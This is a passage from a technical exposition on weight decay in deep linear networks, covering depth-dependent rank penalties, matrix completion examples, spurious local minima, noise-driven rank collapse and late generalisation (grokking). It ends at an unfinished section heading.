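With one layer, weight decay shrinks all directions by the same factor. With two, it subtracts λ from each strength and removes any direction weaker than λ. With three, it keeps a direction only if its strength ρ is above 2λ^(3/4), which is about 0.71 here, and the fitted strength jumps from 0 to 0.35 at that threshold. Strong directions lose less than they do under ridge regression. In this example, the best matrix is zero once λ exceeds 1 with three layers or reaches 2 with two.

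Kamber and Parhi prove that the best end-to-end matrix is unique unless a strength of Φ lies exactly on the threshold. The weights that compute it are not unique, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the product nor the penalty.

### A matrix with one missing entry

As λ goes to 0, the penalty only has to choose among interpolants. Let A* be the cheapest interpolant and A_λ a minimiser of the penalised objective. The objective at A_λ is no larger than at A*, so

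C(A_λ) + λR_L(A_λ) ≤ λR_L(A*).

The risk of A_λ therefore goes to zero, and the Schatten penalty of A_λ never exceeds that of A*. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) gives the same limit, in which vanishing weight decay leads to the zero-loss matrix with the smallest Schatten penalty.

Matrix completion shows what this choice can depend on. Suppose we know three entries of a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, x). The squares of its singular values add up to 9 + x², and their product is |x − 4|. Only x = 4 gives a matrix of rank one. For x up to 4, the square of the nuclear norm is

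9 + x² + 2(4 − x) = 16 + (x − 1)²,

which is smallest at x = 1. The sums Σ_i σ_i^(2/L) for several completions are:

| x | Singular values | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56, 1.56 | **9** | 4.12 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 10 | **4** | 3.08 |
| 2 | 3.56, 0.56 | 13 | 4.12 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 4.24, 0.24 | 18 | 4.47 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 25 | 5 | **2.92** |
| 5 | 5.83, 0.17 | 34 | 6 | 3.55 |

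A single layer fills the gap with zero, because its penalty treats every entry separately. Two layers give x = 1, and three give the rank-one completion x = 4. In the three-layer column, moving x from 3.9 to 4 lowers the penalty by 0.043, almost as much as moving it from 2 to 3.9, because even a small singular value adds a lot to the penalty when raised to the power 2/3.

With three layers, though, the penalty is not always smallest at the lowest-rank completion. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs*, use a matrix with rows (1, x) and (ε, 1), where x is the missing entry. The matrix has rank one only at x = 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, x is then 10 and the only nonzero singular value is 10.1. A small x instead gives two singular values close to 1, so the sum of their powers is about 2 at any depth. With three layers, the sum for the rank-one completion is 4.67,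 and it drops below 2 only with seven layers or more. Finding the lowest-rank completion is NP-hard in general, so a penalty that was always smallest there would be hard to minimise.

Weight decay can favour a high effective rank where gradient flow without it would lower the effective rank. In Razin and Cohen's example, the matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), and unpenalised gradient flow can send x to infinity and the effective rank towards 1. The two singular values always multiply to 1, so Σ_i σ_i^(2/L) is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when both are 1, which happens at x = 0. The interpolant with the smallest penalty therefore has the highest effective rank at every depth. The low-rank bias from small starting weights is different from the one from weight decay, even though both get stronger with depth.

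### Ordinary regression gives the same interpolant at every depth

In regression we usually observe every output for every training input, and in that case the interpolant with the smallest weight decay penalty is the same at every depth. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the training inputs, so P leaves every x_i unchanged and sends vectors orthogonal to them to zero. If A is an interpolant, so is AP, because APx_i = Ax_i = y_i. All interpolants agree on the span of the inputs, so AP is the same matrix for every interpolant A.

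The projection also never increases a singular value. To see this, split

AAᵀ = (AP)(AP)ᵀ + A(I − P)Aᵀ.

The eigenvalues of AAᵀ are the squared singular values of A. The last term has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it to the first term can't lower any of the first term's eigenvalues. Each singular value of AP is therefore at most the corresponding one of A, and all of them are equal only if A = AP. So any penalty that increases with every singular value has its unique minimum at AP. Both the sum of squares and Σ_i σ_i^(2/L) for every L are penalties of this kind, so the interpolant with the smallest penalty is the minimum-norm interpolant at any depth.

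For example, suppose the only training input is (1, 2), with target (10, 5). The minimum-norm interpolant has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) and singular values 5 and 0. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (1, 2) also fits, but its singular values are about 5.40 and 0.93, so its weight-decay penalty is larger at every depth.

Special cases of this were already known. *Closed-Form Solutions to A Category of Nuclear Norm Minimization Problems* (2010) proves that the interpolant with the smallest nuclear norm is unique and has a closed form, which covers the case L = 2. *Beyond Moore-Penrose Part I* (2017) shows that, when every example has its own output, the minimum-norm solution also minimises the sum of p-th powers of the singular values for every finite p ≥ 1. The projection argument also covers powers below 1, which correspond to networks with more than two layers and are outside the scope of these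 earlier results.

*Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* concludes from the vanishing-penalty limit that weight decay leads to a low-rank solution. In regression with all outputs observed, this is true, but not because of depth. The minimum-norm interpolant is a projection of every other interpolant, and projection can't raise the rank, so it already has the lowest rank of any interpolant. Training a single matrix with a vanishing ridge penalty gives the same solution.

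Depth matters when λ is not tiny, as the table of shrunken strengths shows. But part of the argument still applies at any λ > 0. Replacing A by AP leaves the risk unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the best matrix maps input directions that never occur in the training data to zero.

The argument doesn't apply to matrix completion, which is a regression with missing outputs. In the example with rows (1, 2) and (2, x), the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). We observe both outputs for (1, 0), but only the first output for (0, 1). The inputs span the whole space, so P is the identity, and the interpolants still differ in the missing output.

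In classification, the labels fix which output should be largest but leave the output values free. With a single output, A is one row and its representation cost L‖A‖^(2/L) increases with its norm, so weight decay favours the ordinary maximum-margin classifier at every depth. With several classes, the preferred matrix can change with depth. Dai and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the logistic loss favours small weights even without a penalty, so the representation cost is also relevant to classifiers trained without weight decay.

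### When the layers have missing connections

The identity assumes that every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. If some connections are missing, the same penalty on the weights amounts to a different penalty on the function, even for networks with a single output.

Dai and colleagues describe the two-layer case through its hidden units. A hidden unit with input weights u and output weight a contributes the vector v = au to the end-to-end weights β, and the smallest sum of squared weights that produces v is 2‖v‖. The representation cost of β is therefore twice the smallest total length of vectors that add up to β, where each vector may use only the inputs connected to its hidden unit. For example, if β = (3, 4) and a hidden unit is connected to both inputs, that unit can supply the whole vector, and the representation cost is 2 × 5 = 10. In a diagonal network each hidden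 unit is connected to one input, so the cost is 2 × (3 + 4) = 14.

A diagonal network with L layers and one output has the representation cost L Σ_i |β_i|^(2/L), since each input has its own chain of weights. With two layers, vanishing weight decay therefore selects the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is also where gradient flow ends from tiny equal starting weights. With three layers the two can differ. For example, if the inputs (0.4, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0, 1) both have target 1, the interpolants satisfy β_2 = β_3 = 1 − 0.4β_1, which include (0, 1, 1) and (2.5, 0, 0). The sum of absolute values is 2 for the first and 2.5 for the second, and gradient flow from tiny equal starting weights ends near (0, 1, 1) with two or more layers. But the sum of |β_i|^(2/3) is 2 for the first and 1.84 for the second, so with three layers (2.5, 0, 0) has the lower representation cost,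 and it uses one input instead of two.

When a network has several outputs and all its layers are diagonal except the last, weight decay penalises each input in proportion to the length of its column in A, raised to the power 2/L. This encourages the network to drop an input for all outputs at once, whereas in a fully connected network weight decay encourages dropping singular directions, which usually mix many inputs.

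A linear convolution that wraps around at the ends multiplies each frequency of its input by a separate number, so a stack of L such convolutions is a diagonal network in the frequency domain. Dai and colleagues show that if the filters are as wide as the input, the representation cost is L times the sum of the magnitudes of the predictor's Fourier coefficients, each raised to the power 2/L. Weight decay then favours predictors made of few frequencies.

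Shortcuts, which let the signal skip some layers, make the penalty depend on the scale of the function. Suppose a network has a single input x and two separate paths, one with one weight and one with three, whose outputs are added. The penalty for computing 0.1x is 0.01 on the short path and 0.65 on the long one. For 10x, it is 100 on the short path and 13.9 on the long one. Dai and colleagues prove that the penalty for a residual network approaches that of its shallowest path for small functions and that of its deepest path for large ones.

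Weight decay can't produce every penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that a feedforward linear network with paths of equal length and no reused weights can produce the sum of |β_i|^p only if 2/p is a whole number. No such network produces the elastic net, which adds the sum of absolute values and a multiple of the length of β. The exponent 2/L also appears in nonlinear networks. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, find a Schatten penalty when linear layers precede a single nonlinear one, and Ongie and Parhi show that the representation cost of a deep ReLU network scales as the size of the function to the same power.

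## Can weight decay make training get stuck?

Weight decay can make training get stuck if the network has at least three weight matrices. Without weight decay, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, and this remains true with weight decay if there are only two matrices. With three or more, the regularised loss can have several local minima of different ranks, and the network with all weights zero is always one of them. A network that starts with small weights may then learn only the strongest directions of its target, or nothing at all. Mini-batch noise can move training from one local minimum to another but, if the weight decay and the steps are small, only towards lower rank.

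### One direction at a time

For whitened inputs and squared error, weight decay acts on each singular direction separately. If a direction has strength ρ in the target, its best strength s in the fitted network minimises (ρ − s)² + λL s^(2/L). With two layers, s rises gradually from zero as λ falls below ρ.

To see what training does, we need the weights. In a balanced chain of two equal weights w, the strength is s = w² and the objective is

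ρ² − 2(ρ − λ)w² + w⁴.

When λ is above ρ, this loss has a single minimum at w = 0. When λ is below ρ, the origin is a local maximum, and gradient flow from any nonzero starting point converges to one of the two minima at w = ±√(ρ − λ).

With three layers, s = w³ and the objective is

ρ² + 3λw² − 2ρw³ + w⁶.

Near zero, w³ is much smaller than w², so the objective rises on both sides of the origin for every λ > 0. Any other point with zero slope must satisfy

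w(ρ − w³) = λ.

The left side is zero at w = 0, peaks at w³ = ρ/4 and returns to zero at w³ = ρ. If λ is below the peak value 3(ρ/4)^(4/3), the equation has two positive solutions. The smaller is the top of a barrier, and the larger is a second minimum.

This second minimum is better than the one at zero only if λ < (ρ/2)^(4/3), which is the threshold ρ > 2λ^(3/4) again. At exactly that value its strength is s = ρ/2. So as λ falls, the best strength jumps from zero to half the target strength. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derive both thresholds for any depth. A direction becomes worth learning at

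λ = ρ^(2−2/L) (L − 2)^(1−2/L) / (L − 1)^(2−2/L),

and with three or more layers the second minimum already exists at a λ that is L/2^(2−2/L) times as large. For the target with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Layers | Event as λ falls | ρ = 2 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direction switches on | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Second minimum appears | 1.19 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Second minimum becomes the best | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
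| 10 | Second minimum appears | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 10 | Second minimum becomes the best | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

(Some papers halve the squared error, which halves every λ in the table. The directions then switch on at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with two layers, and at about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08 with three.)

Between the two thresholds, a network can keep a direction even though dropping it would lower the regularised loss. Below both, the direction's strength can stay at zero even though learning it would lower the loss. Suppose a three-layer network has learned a direction with ρ = 1 and we slowly raise λ. The strength shrinks to 0.25 at λ ≈ 0.47 and then collapses to zero. If we lower λ again, the strength stays at zero, because zero is still a local minimum. In a two-layer network, a tiny disturbance is enough for the strength to recover once λ is low enough.

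### The starting weights decide the rank

For small λ the barrier lies near w = λ/ρ. A direction whose three weights start below it decays to zero, and one that starts above it grows. Take λ = 0.1, and let all the directions of a three-layer network start aligned with the target and with the same weight. The barriers are at about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for the strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, so gradient flow ends as follows:

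| Starting weight | Rank at the end | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.93 |

A two-layer network would learn all three directions from each of these starts.

Without weight decay, starting near zero only slows training, and the network learns its directions in order. In a network with three or more layers, adding weight decay means that weights that start too small permanently prevent it from learning some directions. Depth makes this worse, because the barrier the weights must start above is near (λ/ρ)^(1/(L−2)) for L layers. For ten layers, ρ = 1 and λ = 0.01, each weight has to start above about 0.56.

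### The bad minimum at zero

The same reasoning applies to weight matrices. With three or more layers, every term in the network's output is a product of at least three weights, so the second derivatives of the risk are all zero at the origin. Weight decay adds positive curvature in every direction, so the origin is a local minimum for any data.

In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved that weight decay can create a local minimum at the origin, where all the weights are zero, that isn't the global minimum. Their proof covers networks with a single output and noise in the hidden units, such as dropout, which switches units off at random during training. With two layers, the origin is the global minimum if the length of the correlation vector E[xy] is at most λ, the strength of the weight decay, and a saddle otherwise. With more layers, the origin is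 a local minimum even when the global minimum is elsewhere. The theorems about local minima without weight decay therefore don't carry over to the way people usually train networks.

Noise in the units makes learning harder still. If the noise has variance σ² and every hidden layer has width d, in very deep networks each hidden layer multiplies the squared correlation needed for a non-zero solution by 1 + σ²/d. With d = 10 and σ² = 1, twenty hidden layers multiply it by 6.7.

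Ziyin and colleagues also estimated that common initialisation schemes, which set the size of the random weights from the layer width alone, can start a network inside the basin around zero when inputs and targets are weakly correlated. In their simulations, nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of width 32 stayed at the trivial solution on such tasks, while linear regression did not. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR10 with increasing weight decay. Its performance eventually dropped to that of a model that has learned nothing, which never happened with a linear model. They were cautious about comparing nonlinear networks with deep linear ones, because the two are similar only near the origin, and only if the activation function is smooth there.

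### A map of the whole landscape

Training can also stop at points other than zero. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every point where the gradient is zero, for squared error and whitened inputs. At each point, the layers are balanced and the singular directions of the end-to-end matrix match those of the target. Each strength solves the same equation as in the single chain, so it is zero, at the barrier or at the second minimum.

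In the example with three layers and λ = 0.1, this gives three choices for each of the three directions, so there are 27 end-to-end matrices. Only four belong to local minima: the zero matrix, and the matrices that keep the strongest direction, the strongest two or all three, with each kept direction at its second minimum. The table of starting weights lists their objectives. The other 23 belong to saddles with a direction of negative curvature.

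A network that has learned the direction of strength 1 but not the one of strength 2 is at a saddle, even though each chain on its own is at a minimum. This is because the full network can also rotate its singular directions, and turning the weaker direction a little towards the stronger one lowers the objective. The aligned starts in the example above rule out such rotations. From a random start, training can therefore end with too few directions, but it almost never ends with a weaker direction in place of a stronger one.

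Chen and colleagues also show that, with three or more layers, the landscape has flat saddles, which have no direction of negative curvature, only if λ exactly equals the value at which the second minimum of some direction appears. For any other λ, gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, though not necessarily the best one. Under a mild condition on the widths, it converges at a linear rate. Without weight decay, deep networks always have flat saddles, and proofs of convergence have to follow the path of training.

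Weight decay turns some of the flat saddles into local minima of less than full rank. Ladewig and colleagues point out that as λ shrinks to zero, these minima approach saddles of the unpenalised risk. Those saddles are the best approximations of the target with rank 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gradient flow from small initial weights pauses near them as the loss falls in steps. With weight decay, the network can stay there permanently.

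By contrast, weight decay simplifies the set of global minima. For almost every target the best end-to-end matrix is unique, and Kamber and Parhi prove that every layer then has the same norm at every global minimum. For a single chain, they show that the curvature is also the same at all global minima. Without a penalty, the curvature can vary. The risk ½(ab − 1)² is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but its largest curvature is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Weight decay removes unbalanced solutions like the second.

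Kamber and Parhi encountered the local minima when they tested the predicted penalty threshold above which the best matrix is zero. They trained three- and four-layer networks on random Gaussian matrices for 5,000 steps. The end-to-end matrix collapsed to zero above the threshold, but they had to search over training settings separately at each penalty level to find the right solutions.

### A cascade of phase transitions

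In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in a system's state, such as water freezing. Ladewig and colleagues apply this idea to deep linear networks. The penalty λ corresponds to an external field, and the singular values of the trained network describe its state. As λ falls, the network goes through one transition for each singular direction that links inputs and targets, and each transition raises the network's rank by one.

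With two layers the transitions are continuous, and training slows down near them. If λ = ρ and both weights of the chain start at w = 1, the weights shrink as 1/√(1 + 4t), so they reach about 0.1 at time 25 and 0.01 only at time 2,500. If λ is well above ρ, they shrink exponentially. If λ is below ρ, a tiny weight grows at a rate of 2(ρ − λ), which is only 0.02 when ρ = 1 and λ = 0.99. A two-layer network near a threshold can therefore look stuck when it is only training slowly. With three or more layers the transitions are jumps, and without noise the network can get permanently stuck on the wrong side of one.

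The exact formulas assume that the data are aligned, meaning that the directions along which the inputs vary match the input directions that the target uses. Real data rarely satisfy this, and any finite sample violates it slightly. For unaligned data and two layers, Ladewig and colleagues show that the first direction still appears when λ falls below the largest singular value of the covariance between inputs and targets. The learned directions then rotate as λ changes. Their numerical examples with two and three layers behave much like the aligned case, although the exact transition points differ between samples. They expect unaligned data to create no additional minima but have not proved this.

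Their tests on nonlinear networks are limited. One used a network with two hidden layers of 20 tanh units, trained on Gaussian data. The singular values of its layers jumped at penalties close to those predicted for linear networks. This is weak evidence that the predictions hold for nonlinear networks, because a linear map is already the best predictor for such data.

The other test uses earlier runs on MNIST with a sigmoid network that has two hidden layers of 128 units. For large penalties, the effective rank was similar in every layer and jumped at the same penalties as accuracy did. When λ was below about 0.02, the layers' effective ranks diverged and the singular values no longer appeared suddenly. Ladewig and colleagues interpret this as the point where the network becomes properly nonlinear and the linear description fails. The theory therefore seems to describe the start of learning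 under strong weight decay, but not training with the weaker penalties at which the MNIST network behaves nonlinearly.

### Jumps that go only one way

So far training has been free of noise. Wang and Jacot study what happens to the local minima in matrix completion when each step uses one randomly chosen observed entry. They sort the minima into three groups: those whose rank is too low to fit the observed entries, those with the lowest rank that fits, and those that fit with a higher rank than necessary.

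The first group is easy to avoid. If λ is small, gradient descent first fits the data as if there were no penalty, and only later reduces the norm of the weights. The third group is harder to avoid. For small enough λ, there is always a local minimum that fits the data with the lowest possible rank, but finding that fit is NP-hard, so no method can be expected to reach it every time.

Mini-batch noise gives training a way out of the third group. Each step multiplies all weights by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size, and then corrects the error on one entry. For each rank r, Wang and Jacot define a set B_r of weights that meet three conditions. The layers are nearly balanced, their norms stay below a bound, and each layer has at most r singular values that are not small. For L ≥ 3 and small enough λ and η, they prove two things:

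- Once the weights are in B_r, they stay there, whichever entries come next.
- From any starting point, the weights enter B_r sooner or later with probability 1, for every r of at least 1.

The first part uses the barrier from the single chain. When a direction has weights of size w, the gradient for any one entry changes them by at most a constant times ηw^(L−1), because it contains the other L − 1 layers as factors. The penalty shrinks them by 2ηλw. With three or more layers and small enough w, the shrinkage is always larger than the gradient's effect. With two layers, both effects are proportional to w, so the data can make a small direction grow again if the signal is strong enough.

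This also explains why the noise cannot reverse a jump, since it comes from the same gradients and carries the same small factor. Many earlier analyses replaced mini-batch noise with random noise of constant size on every weight, which can push a direction back over the barrier, so they predict jumps both ways. Wang and Jacot conclude that this approximation is misleading here.

For the second part, suppose the randomly drawn entries all happen to lie in the same r rows of the matrix for a long time. The data then don't correct the last-layer weights for the other rows, so the penalty shrinks them almost to zero. The end-to-end matrix then has rank about r, and by the first part it cannot regain the lost directions. This takes a time T of roughly 1/(λη), up to logarithmic factors, and such a run of draws has probability at least (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix. This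 probability is tiny, but it is positive at every moment, so such a run eventually happens.

The theorem also holds for r = 1, so if training continues forever, the weights end up near rank one or lower, even if fitting the data requires rank five. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training long enough to lose the unnecessary directions but stopping before the necessary ones are lost too.

### The 2 × 2 experiment

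Wang and Jacot report that it is hard to find a problem that gradient descent fails to solve but mini-batch training can solve in reasonable time. They chose the matrix with rows (1, x) and (ε, 1), which has rank one only if the missing entry x is 1/ε. For small ε, gradient descent almost always ends at a rank-two solution with a small x.

The experiment used a three-layer network of width 100, trained with ε = 0.25, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 after 500 steps at a lower η to avoid divergence. These values of λ and η are too large for the network to fit the entries precisely, so copies were started at several points during the run with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, which let them settle. At around step 2,000, the main network's second singular value became tiny relative to its first. Copies started before this drop got the missing entry wrong, while those started after it found the rank-one solution.

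The jump did not lower the objective. For three layers, weight decay penalises the sum Σσ^(2/3). Among exact fits, this sum is smallest at x ≈ 0.52, where it is about 1.98, and it is 2.62 at the rank-one fit, x = 4. With the final small penalty, the network thus ended at a local minimum that has a higher objective than the fit at x ≈ 0.52 but recovers the low-rank matrix. Where the noise moves the network depends on rank rather than on the value of the objective.

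The mechanism in the proof is very unlikely to have caused this jump. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, a weight that receives no correction shrinks by 4 per cent per step, so it takes 56 steps to shrink tenfold. Two of the three known entries are in the second row, and the chance of drawing only those for 56 consecutive steps is about one in seven billion. With such large steps, a milder imbalance in the draws was probably enough. The theorem guarantees that jumps happen, but its probability bound gives little indication of how often.

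Deeper networks jumped more often in one experiment. Wang and Jacot trained five three-layer and five four-layer networks with ε = 0.1, all on the same schedule, which kept the large penalty until step 5,000. All of the four-layer networks jumped, at different times, and none of the three-layer ones did. This fits the barrier calculation, in which more layers mean a wider basin around zero for each direction, but ten runs on one tiny matrix are little evidence for larger problems.

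Another experiment alternated between phases with large λ and η and phases with small λ and η, at ε = 0.2. In five runs of a three-layer network, all the jumps came in the phases with large values, and the networks settled in the phases with small ones. A network that had already settled could still jump in a later phase with large values.

Wang and Jacot name two main limits. The average wait for a jump can be extremely long, and shortening it requires large steps, which make training very noisy. The proof also assumes that each step draws an entry independently of the earlier ones, so the same entry can come up many times in succession. In practice, people shuffle the data and go through every example once per epoch. No row can then go without a correction for more than about two epochs, so a jump would have to happen within that time, which may be impossible on some problems.

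## What happens when training goes on after the data are fitted?

When the weight decay coefficient λ is small, weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights only once the network has fitted the data and the gradient of the risk is close to zero. Over a time of order 1/λ, it then moves the weights through the set of interpolating solutions towards smaller norm. The network's predictions on new data can change completely during that time, while its training error stays almost the same.

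### One example, three weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a linear model that has three weights and one training example, x = (1, 1, 1) with target 3. If gradient flow starts at (3, 1, 0), where the model predicts 4, it moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the example, about (2.67, 0.67, −0.33).

This interpolant is the sum of (1, 1, 1) and a remainder (1.67, −0.33, −1.33) at right angles to x. The loss has no effect on the remainder, which therefore decays as e^(−2λt). The sum s of the weights obeys ds/dt = −6(s − 3) − 2λs. At λ = 0.01, the gap between s and its final value halves every 0.12 units of time, and the remainder halves every 35 units.

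If the true weights are (1, 1, 1) and new inputs have independent standard normal entries, the expected squared test error is the squared distance of the weights from (1, 1, 1):

| Time | Weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | (2.63, 0.67, −0.31) | 0.0001 | 4.48 |
| 10 | (2.36, 0.72, −0.09) | 0.0001 | 3.13 |
| 100 | (1.22, 0.95, 0.82) | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
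| 300 | (1.00, 1.00, 0.99) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The test error falls smoothly from the start, and looks like a long plateau followed by a drop only when the time axis is logarithmic. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that ridge regression can improve long after fitting the training data, and also notes that regression losses typically decay without an explicit plateau.

### The two-phase theorem

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training splits into the same two phases for a wide class of models. They keep the starting weights fixed, let λ go to 0 and make two assumptions:

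- The loss is smooth, and gradient flow without a penalty stays bounded. Together with a mild technical condition, this ensures that the unpenalised flow converges. It rules out classifiers that separate the data perfectly, because their weights grow for ever.
- The flow's limit belongs to a smooth connected set of points where the gradient is zero. On this set, the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the set, by at least a fixed amount.

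In the first phase, the penalised path stays close to the unpenalised one, and over any fixed period the gap between them goes to zero as λ does. The weights therefore come close to the interpolant that the unpenalised flow would have reached, and the time this takes grows only like log(1/λ).

The second phase takes a time of order 1/λ. If we measure time in units of 1/λ, the path converges to a flow on the set of minima. At each point, this flow moves along the set in the direction that reduces the norm of the weights fastest.

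To see why, let Φ(θ) be the point where unpenalised training from θ would end. All points on an unpenalised path lead to the same end, so following the gradient of the loss doesn't change Φ. Only the penalty can change it, at a speed proportional to λ. Near the set of minima, a small change in θ moves Φ by the part of that change that runs along the set. The penalty adds −2λθ to the velocity of θ, so Φ moves with the part of −2λθ that runs along the set, which is the direction along the set that reduces the norm fastest.

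Musat independently proved a closely related result. Weights that start at zero loss stay as close to the zero-loss set as we like if λ is small enough, and near that set the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to it. He then trained small two-layer networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely while the test error was falling.

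The guarantee about the end point is weaker. As λ goes to 0, the final weights approach points where no small move along the set lowers the norm to first order. These points may not have the smallest norm on the set. If the drift ends at a strict local minimum of the norm, the final weights converge to it. But in linear networks with several hidden units, the minima are generally not strict, because the hidden units can be rotated freely.

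### Layers become balanced

Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance between neighbouring layers, W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ, in proportion to e^(−4λt). *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the same law for a pair of weights inside a larger model.

In the two-weight chain with target 1, gradient flow from (2, 0) fits the data near (2.06, 0.49). The drift then follows the hyperbola ab = 1. At λ = 0.01, the weights are near (1.55, 0.64) at time 17 and (1.02, 0.98) at time 100. The sum of their squares falls from about 4.5 to 2, but the function barely changes, because one example determines it. The drift can change predictions only if the data don't fully determine the function.

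The decay also limits how long lazy training can last. Starting weights of size α typically give an imbalance of order α², which falls to order 1 after a time of about ln(α)/(2λ). Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, found the same time with a different argument, for networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all weights are multiplied by c. These include all deep linear networks. Their starting weights are large, but the initial output is zero. While the weights are still large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like its linearisation. Weight decay shrinks the weights as αe^(−2λt), and the lazy phase ends when they reach order 1.

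Lyu and colleagues proved that this switch is sharp. For any small c, the network still matches the linearised solution at time (1 − c)ln(α)/(2λ), but by time (1 + c)ln(α)/(2λ) it is close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm among interpolants. Their result requires α to go to infinity while λ shrinks as a power of α. Boursier and colleagues allow any initialisation and describe how the network drifts after it fits the data.

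### A matrix recovered late

Boursier and colleagues tested the theory on matrix completion, using a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with half of its entries known. They used two 20 × 10 factors U and V, drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution, and set λ = 0.001 with a step size of 0.01. Their loss halves the penalty and sums the squared errors rather than averaging them. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

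The training error dropped to nearly zero by time 1. At that point, all ten singular values of UVᵀ were large and the error on the full matrix was high. Around time 100, seven of them began to decay towards zero, and the other three moved towards the singular values of the true matrix. By about time 10,000, the network had recovered the matrix. The drift lowers ‖U‖² + ‖V‖², whose smallest value for a given product UVᵀ is twice the nuclear norm of that product, so we would expect the rank to fall.

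The theorem doesn't fully cover this run. Boursier and colleagues' proof that the set of minima is smooth applies only to much wider factors, and only away from points where the factors lose rank. The drift towards a low-rank matrix leads to exactly those points. A chain of two weights with target 0 shows the problem. Its zero-loss set is the pair of lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, the point of smallest norm. The loss becomes flatter as the weights approach the origin, so the second assumption fails. Whether the theorem extends to such end points is still open.

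Musat proves that the zero-loss set has no singular points for almost every choice of targets, but the exceptions include the targets here, which are 200 entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. Such matrices have only 111 degrees of freedom, so the targets they can produce have measure zero in the 200-dimensional space of possible targets.

Lyu and colleagues proved recovery for symmetric matrix completion. They write the matrix as UUᵀ − VVᵀ and start both factors near a multiple of the identity. Gradient flow with weight decay then ends near the true d × d matrix with high probability if that matrix has low rank, its entries are spread out evenly enough and the number of observations is at least of order d log² d. Early in training, by contrast, the network fills every unknown entry with zero, because the gradient of the loss only changes entries of U and V in the same positions as observed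 entries.

One experiment used a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank one, with 5 per cent of the entries known and α = 10. The training loss fell within about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. The formula for this delay predicts about 230,000 steps, only about a quarter of the observed figure.

Boursier and colleagues saw similar delays in two other models. One was a two-layer diagonal network learning a sum of three Fourier terms from 12 points. After fitting the points, it drifted to the interpolant whose coefficients had the smallest sum of absolute values. Without a penalty, gradient flow from tiny weights would also have found this interpolant, but more slowly.

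The other was a two-layer network with 100 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It was trained on ten points from a function built from three such units. By time 1 the training loss was near zero, but the fitted function was still inaccurate between the points. By about time 100,000 the norm had fallen a lot, and the fitted function had few kinks, like the true one. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks because it requires a smooth loss. This single run only shows that the same pattern can occur in them.

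### Grokking, and its reverse

Grokking is an improvement in test performance that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. The term comes from a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues on small networks that learned modular arithmetic. The two-phase theorem explains how such a delay can arise, but not why test performance improves, because it covers only the weights and the training loss.

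If the true weights in the three-weight example are (3, 0, 0) rather than (1, 1, 1), the training example and the path of the weights stay the same. But the test error is 0.67 just after the fit, and it rises to 6 as the weights drift to (1, 1, 1).

Lyu and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal networks for classification, starting from large weights. These networks first find the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, and weight decay later moves them towards a sparse one. When the true classifier used only 3 of 100,000 inputs, test accuracy was poor at first and later jumped to 100 per cent, an effect known as grokking. On data with a large ordinary margin, test accuracy reached 100 per cent early and then fell to nearly 50 per cent, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking.

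Whether the drift helps depends on how well the penalty suits the target. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports sparse-recovery and low-rank problems in which weight decay alone causes the test error to change abruptly late in training, but the model does not generalise. Adding depth could shorten the delay.

There is still a reason to expect the drift to help on average. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, consider regression with Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, and interpolants that differ from the minimum-norm one by a random displacement. The displacement raises the expected test error by its squared length. The fit from (3, 1, 0) is better than the minimum-norm solution for the target (3, 0, 0) because the start happened to be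 near the target.

### Is weight decay necessary?

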